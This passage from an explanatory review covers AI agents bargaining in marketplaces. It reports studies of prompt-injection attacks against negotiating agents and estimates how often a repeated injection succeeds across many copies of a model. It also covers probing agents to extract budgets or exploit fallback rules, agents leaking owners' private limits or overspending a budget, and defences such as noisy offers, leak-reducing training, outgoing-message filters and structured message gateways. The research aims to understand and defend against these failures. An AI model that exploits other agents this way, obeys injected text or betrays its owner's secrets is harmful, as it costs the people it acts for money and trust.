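General capability explains only part of these differences. Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen2.5 bargained better than smaller ones, but Liu found no statistically significant effect of size within two newer model families, though that test measured loyalty to the owner as well as price. In TERMS-Bench, GLM-5.1 captured more of the surplus than GPT-5.5. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain did much better than GPT-5.4 in the same role, so an owner might gain more from specialised training than from a stronger general model.

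Instructions can also matter, but their effect varied across studies. In Anthropic's office market, telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) re-ran markets in which employees' agents traded books. Across dozens of runs of each market, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In MIT's competition, every agent used the same model, and instructions alone produced clear winners and losers. The MIT entrants had several days to refine their instructions, while Anthropic's participants had only a short interview with their agents.

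A weaker agent's loss doesn't always benefit the other side. In the office market, people with the stronger model completed about two more deals each, and both sides lose when they miss a deal. In the book market, outcomes fell short mainly because agents knew too little about what their owners wanted to read. Some losses come from the agent's own mistakes. Stanford HAI describes a buyer's agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone. The seller benefited without needing a stronger agent.

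People may well stay with a weaker agent, because they can't easily see what it costs them. Of the 28 people in the office market who had the weaker model in one run and the stronger in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker's, a split that chance could easily produce. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair. But each person saw the results of only a few small trades, and nobody told them which model had made which deal. Published comparisons could make the difference obvious, and people could then switch if they could afford to.

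The studies therefore support the narrower claim that, where prices are negotiable, an agent that bargains better will usually save or earn its owner some money at the other side's expense. No study has followed real users long enough to show whether the same people keep losing.

### Does one weakness work against every copy of a model?

If thousands of sellers use the same model, a buyer that finds one weakness might be able to use it against all of them. The weakness would have to come from the model rather than from one owner's instructions, and the same approach would have to work in other deals and keep working until the buyer has used it widely.

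MIT's competition gives some evidence that weaknesses come from the model. The agent that used injected text faced every other entrant, and they all ran on GPT-4o-mini with different instructions. It ranked high for value claimed, which suggests that different instructions didn't reliably protect its opponents. The preference for first proposals is more widespread. It appeared in every model that Bansal and colleagues tested, so a business could exploit it without knowing which model a customer used.

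But a weakness found in one market may not carry over to another. Bansal and colleagues tested both restaurant and contractor markets, but note Gemini 2.5 Flash's vulnerability to the stronger injection only in the restaurant market. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. A message that works on one agent may therefore fail on another that runs the same model with different instructions.

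None of the models in Liu's study followed every injected instruction, so a message won't necessarily work against every copy of a model. But an attacker can still succeed often by sending it to many agents. At a 5% success rate, the lowest Liu measured, sending it to 10,000 agents would produce about 500 successes. Sending it to every agent could also be easier than first identifying each one's model.

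The risk to a single owner depends on why an attack sometimes fails. If a message works 30% of the time because the model's replies vary at random, an attacker that can try five times has an 83% chance of success against any one agent. If it works 30% of the time because only some owners' instructions leave an opening, repeating it gains nothing against the other 70%. Liu's main results come from one run of each scenario, so they don't show which explanation is right.

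The bots in the Ethereum case shared a weakness because they all depended on the same relay, and a single update could fix it. The provider of a commercial language model could likewise update the model for all customers at once. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model that sellers have already downloaded. Each seller would have to replace their own copy, and those who hadn't heard about the problem would remain exposed.

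## What protects an agent from being probed and exploited?

A seller can replace a model that has a known weakness, but a prober can also exploit a sound agent by working out its limit. Some defences have already come up. An agent can pose as a different type, an auction can make honest bidding the best strategy, and a no-swap-regret learner limits what an opponent can gain by luring it. Other defences disguise the agent's offers, train it to keep secrets, control what each side sees, make probing expensive, or let a court undo the deal.

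### Adding noise to offers

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's agent that has $3,000 to spend on health insurance and offers $2,600, $2,850 and then $2,950. Applied to the raises of $250 and $100, the calculation that recovered a seller's limit from two price cuts puts the buyer's budget at about $3,017. Encrypting the budget wouldn't help, because the seller can estimate it from the offers.

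Rani's defence adds random noise to the offers to try to make them differentially private. *Differential privacy* limits how much an output can reveal about a secret, which here means how much the sequence of offers can reveal about the budget. For two budgets that are close enough together, any set of offers can be at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other, apart from a small allowance for rare exceptions. A smaller ε means more privacy. If a prober considers two such budgets equally likely and there are no exceptions, the offers can raise its belief in either one to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, and to 73% when ε is 1. The protection weakens with every offer because the ε values of successive rounds add up.

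The agent starts from a fixed schedule:

plain offer in round t = opening offer + (budget − opening offer) × (t/T)^α

T is the maximum number of rounds, and α sets how quickly the agent concedes. The agent then adds noise, mostly in the early rounds, and caps offers at the budget.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000, and trained three machine-learning predictors on plain offer schedules to guess the budget. A guess counted as correct if it was within $300, which is 5% of the range. The predictors guessed the budget correctly 82% to 83% of the time from plain offers and 33% to 40% of the time from noisy ones. Always guessing the middle of the range would be right about 10% of the time.

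The noise lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4%, and talks took about 43% longer. The agent also paid more, with the final price rising from 89.0% to 90.8% of its budget, or $90 more on a $5,000 budget. Rani counts a higher percentage as a gain, but for a buyer it is a loss. With four times as much noise, the predictors' accuracy fell to 26.5%, but the agent paid 95.4% of its budget. The agent probably paid more because the other side accepts offers that the noise raises and refuses those it lowers.

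The experiment leaves it unclear how much the noise hides. The negotiations were synthetic, and the main predictors had never seen noisy offers, so part of their failure may come from unfamiliar data. Rani also tested a neural network that adapted to the noise, which reached 34.1%, compared with 32.5% for the version that didn't adapt, but a different attack might do much better. In the last round, the offer before noise equals the budget. Half of the random adjustments would raise it further, and the agent caps those at the budget, so it offers exactly its budget about half the time. A prober that knew this rule could look for repeated offers at the same maximum, so either few negotiations lasted that long or the adaptive network was a weak attacker.

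Rani acknowledges that capping offers at the private budget can reveal it. The formal guarantee instead assumes a public ceiling, such as $8,000 for every buyer, but the noise could then push an offer above what the owner can pay. The agent could prevent most such offers by aiming well below its budget, but it would lose more deals. The guarantee would also be very weak at the noise level in the main test. With Rani's settings, ε adds up to more than 28 over three rounds, which allows a set of offers to be over a trillion times as likely under one budget as under another. Rani concedes that the total may be large and also relies on the measured accuracy.

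The observer in these tests was also passive. A real prober can stall to get later, less noisy offers, or negotiate repeatedly with the same agent. If the agent's budget stays the same over 25 negotiations and the noise in each is independent, averaging the offers reduces the noise to a fifth of its original level.

### Training agents to keep secrets

Adding noise to prices doesn't help if the agent states its budget in a message. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. The researchers trained three small open-weight models to reveal less.

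In training, the model replies to an opponent, which is another language model that cannot see the user's private information. The opponent lists the private facts it can infer from the reply and continues the conversation, exploiting those facts if it can. A judge model then scores the reply's usefulness, U, and its leakage, L, each between 0 and 1. Leakage is the share of the private facts that the opponent recovered, with more sensitive facts counting for more. The reward is

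U − 0.5 × L

The model can't score well by stonewalling. A reply that leaks nothing but makes little progress, with a U of 0.33, scores 0.33, while one that makes full progress and leaks a fifth of the private information scores 0.9.

The table shows the results on new scenarios, with two untrained commercial models for comparison:

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
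|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | – | 65% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | – | 66% | – |

Usefulness rose partly because leakage fell, since the usefulness score also drops if the opponent extracts concessions. Simply instructing a model to reason about what to protect was less reliable. It roughly halved Llama's leakage and had no effect on Marin's.

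An agent that says too little also fails its owner. When Huang and colleagues applied two earlier methods for protecting the user to Qwen3-4B, its usefulness fell from 52% to 36% with one and 39% with the other, and one of the methods barely reduced leakage. In another comparison, training the model to write stories also shortened its median negotiation reply from 116 words to 62. The share of replies that leaked nothing and achieved little rose from 0.5% to 19.6%. Loyalty training shortened the average reply only from 113 words to 92, and that share stayed below 2%.

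To see whether the models had learned to protect secrets by lying, Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model before and after training. They found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with no clear increase after training. They left out cases where the law requires disclosure, such as an earlier visa refusal on an immigration form, so an owner who relies on such training still needs a separate check for facts the agent must reveal.

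The training opponent never learned, so the results provide little evidence of how the protection would hold up against a prober that keeps refining its questions until one works. Qwen and Llama did keep more than 80% of the reduction in leakage against an opponent from a different company, but the tests scored one reply at a time and didn't measure what a series of offers reveals. In the most common remaining leak, the agent supported a legitimate request with an unnecessary fact that nobody had asked for.

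Separate software can catch some of these details before they reach the counterpart. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs its company's price limits and stock levels to bargain well but must not reveal them to suppliers. Software outside the agent checks each outgoing message against the company's rules, taking into account who will receive it and whether it makes a binding commitment. Indirect leaks are harder to catch, since a message can reveal deadline pressure without mentioning a deadline. A filter that checks one message at a time would also pass every offer in the health-insurance example.

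### What each side should know

Whoever runs a marketplace can also decide what agents see about one another. If agents could see one another's limits, they would not need to probe for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) tested how this would affect trade by running ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in several kinds of market and changing only what the agents knew.

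One market was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, all running on the same model. Each agent submitted one final price. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In one version, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In the other, they knew everyone's exact value or cost.

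Full disclosure lowered the total gains from trade for nine of the ten models. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gains that the agents achieved:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction still matched the right agents, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. Suppose the buyer values an item at $100 and the seller needs $60. If the seller sees the $100, it may ask for $95, and if the buyer sees the $60, it may bid $65. They then lose a deal worth $40 because each tried to take most of it. When given exact figures, sellers on every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten models bid further below their values. Pairing different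 models didn't remove the problem, as all six combinations that Erdogan and colleagues tested lost between 5 and 15 percentage points.

Part of the damage probably comes from giving the agents only one chance. When a single buyer and seller could exchange six messages, full disclosure improved seven models' scores, where 1 is an equal split and 0 is no deal. With Grok 4.7, however, it raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100% but made the deals very lopsided, and sellers that made the first offer took 98.7% of the surplus.

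Exact figures also helped when good deals were hard to find. In a game where two agents swapped goods, showing each agent the other's exact values hurt several models when there were two kinds of goods, but raised total gains for nine of the ten models when there were ten kinds. With so many possible swaps, an agent needs to know a lot about its counterpart to find the best one. Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed a swap for both agents to accept or refuse. In tests of four models with two kinds of goods, the agents came close to the maximum gains without seeing each other's values.

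Erdogan and colleagues gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator would have to rely on owners to report them, and owners might lie to get a better proposal. Owners would also have to trust the mediator, which would know as much about both sides as an advertising exchange knows about its bidders.

Secrecy can still benefit an individual owner even when full disclosure would raise total gains. In auctions with four of the models, revealing the exact figures only to buyers lowered the sellers' share of the gains, and revealing them only to sellers raised it. These agents profited from knowing more than the other side, unlike the car sellers that learned their buyers' priorities. All the results come from small, artificial markets, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

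### Platform rules that make probing expensive

A marketplace can make probing more expensive by charging for questions or limiting how many are free. In *Paying to Know* (2026), buyers' agents pay for each verified fact about a product. At 50 cents a fact, a buyer who asks four questions pays $2, while a prober that asks four questions in each of fifty conversations to fingerprint the seller's agent pays $100.

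The fee also falls on buyers who are checking for fraud. A buyer may ask about a bike's brakes in three ways to see whether the answers agree, and charging for each question helps a dishonest seller. The payments also create information. *Paying to Know* points out that a seller can set prices using what a buyer asked and when it left. If buyers keep leaving after they learn the delivery date, the seller has discovered a constraint without asking. A platform could exempt questions about safety and condition, but probers would then disguise their questions as safety checks.

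Binding offers stop agents from testing limits with no intention of trading. Suppose ten sellers each have a minimum price of either $60 or $90, with equal probability. If offers aren't binding, a prober can offer $60 to all ten, see who accepts, and walk away knowing every seller's minimum. If offers are binding, it has to buy about five items, for a total of about $300. The rule does little to stop someone who wants one item, because that buyer can offer $60 to one seller at a time and will need about two offers on average.

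Recording an offer is not enough to make it binding. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace for second-hand goods, a seller can accept several offers on the same listing, promising more than it has. The platform records a sale as complete only when both sides confirm it. It also logs every action, including those it blocks, so an operator could spot an agent that repeatedly gets its offers accepted but never confirms a purchase. Rules that make offers binding are harshest on owners whose agents make mistakes, such as the agent that overspent on an iPhone.

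A persistent identity lets a counterpart remember who probed or overcharged it. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses a seller that deals repeatedly with the same buyer. An excessive price damages the relationship even if the buyer refuses it, so a seller that cares about future sales may avoid overcharging. If the seller can return under a new name, it no longer has that reason for restraint.

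The same identity lets a seller build a record of the buyer, which brings back the ratchet effect. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which prices tailored to each customer raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price and lowered customers' total gains by 23%. More than 60% of customers paid less, so a buyer with a low limit might want the seller to recognise it. A platform could avoid part of the problem by giving sellers permanent names and letting buyers prove they are real customers without revealing who they are. Buyers could still probe without gaining a reputation for it.

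Platforms can also stop a counterpart's message from passing as an instruction. In *LLM-X* (2026), agents exchange messages in fixed formats, such as an offer or an acceptance, and a gateway checks each one before delivery. It rejects malformed messages, so an attacker can't put a fake order from the marketplace in a field that accepts only a price. The attacker could still put it in a free-text field, but if the platform removes those fields, buyers can no longer ask about details such as the condition of the brakes. Checking the format also doesn't show whether a price is sensible, so the gateway would let through a $1 offer designed to trigger a badly written fallback rule.

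### Proof that a seller followed its pricing rule

A buyer may probe a seller because it suspects the price depends on who is asking. If the seller could prove how it set the price, the buyer would have less need to probe. Xie uses a theoretical model to work out what such a proof would establish.

Suppose the seller promises to leave buyers 20% of an item's value, and the buyer's owner insists on getting at least 20%. The seller's agent estimates the value at $100 and asks for $80. The buyer's agent estimates it at $90 and will pay at most $72. The deal fails even though both agents followed the same rule. Proof that the seller kept its promise wouldn't close the gap between their prices.

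If the seller can prove that it had good reason to estimate the item's value at $100, the buyer may raise its own estimate and accept a higher price. Proof that the seller followed its pricing rule addresses a different worry, that the agent charged whatever it thought the buyer would pay. A buyer who has this worry and also doubts the item's value may need both kinds of proof.

In one of Xie's numerical examples, proof makes both owners less defensive. The seller restrains its prices instead of letting its agent charge what it can, and the buyer's owner relaxes what would otherwise be a strict limit. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen and has no data on how often it would.

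A seller may provide too little proof because it pays for the system, while part of the benefit goes to buyers who no longer need to investigate. It may also provide too much if the proof mainly helps it justify higher prices.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol already separates signed records of what a user authorised and what is in the cart from the payment itself. Xie notes that these records can't show that a price is fair. A rule can also be harmful even when a seller proves that it followed the rule. For example, an exchange could follow exactly a rule that sets each advertiser's minimum price from that advertiser's past bids.

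Publishing a full pricing rule would also let probers calculate a best response to it without having to probe. A seller can reduce this risk by proving something narrower, for example that no customer paid more than a published maximum.

### When a program trades at an absurd price

If these protections fail, the owner may ask a court to cancel the deal. The leading case on trades between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020.

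B2C2 used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some login details, which cut its own trading program off from outside price data, and few orders remained on the exchange. Quoine's system then wrongly classified some customers' loans as having too little security and began buying ether for them at any available price. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, for times when the market was too thin to provide a normal price. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

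B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that its customers would never knowingly have paid such a price, and that a contract is void if one side makes a fundamental mistake and the other side knows it. But programs had made the contracts, and a program can't know anything in the legal sense, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

Four of the five judges considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had realised that anyone who accepted the fallback price would be making a mistake, or had tried to profit from such a mistake. They concluded that he had not, so the contracts stood and Quoine had no right to reverse them. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the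 trades, and that any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach makes a prober's preparation legally important. The seller's agent described earlier accepts any offer after ten rounds, even $1. A buyer whose agent found this rule by chance could say, like B2C2, that nobody on its side had expected it. That would be much harder for a buyer that had found the rule by rehearsing with copies of the agent and then told its own agent to wait for round ten. Its test records could show that it knew the seller would never have agreed to $1. Under Mance's approach, even the first buyer might lose the deal, because the price alone would alert a reasonable trader that something was wrong.

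The judges in *Quoine* were dealing with software that always gives the same output for the same input. Nobody writes down in advance the prices that a language-model agent will offer, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge settles the matter. A court could look instead at the owner's instructions, at what the owner knew about the model, or at the agent's written reasoning, but *Quoine* does not settle which of these would count. If a court did consider the reasoning, it would hurt the case of an owner whose agent wrote "the seller has clearly made an error" and accepted anyway.

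### What lawmakers and developers have done

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article in the legal-technology press about Project Deal, says in its headline that the legal frameworks for agent-to-agent markets don't exist, which is too strong for the basic question of whether agents can make contracts.

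In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law that addresses cases where an automated system does something its user could not reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This would protect the seller with the ten-round rule better than the majority's test in *Quoine*, because "should have known" covers a buyer that didn't plan the trick. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

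Other laws restrict how a business uses what it has learned about people. A 2025 New York law requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Both laws were written with human customers in mind, and it is less clear how they apply when one agent tricks another whose owner never sees the conversation.

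Developers also have to decide how hard their agents should push. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms to understand how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side, before it has its own agents negotiate. Lawyers are a useful model because their professional rules already cover bluffing. But a lawyer who breaks those rules can lose their licence, whereas an agent has none, so its developer or owner would have to bear the penalty instead.
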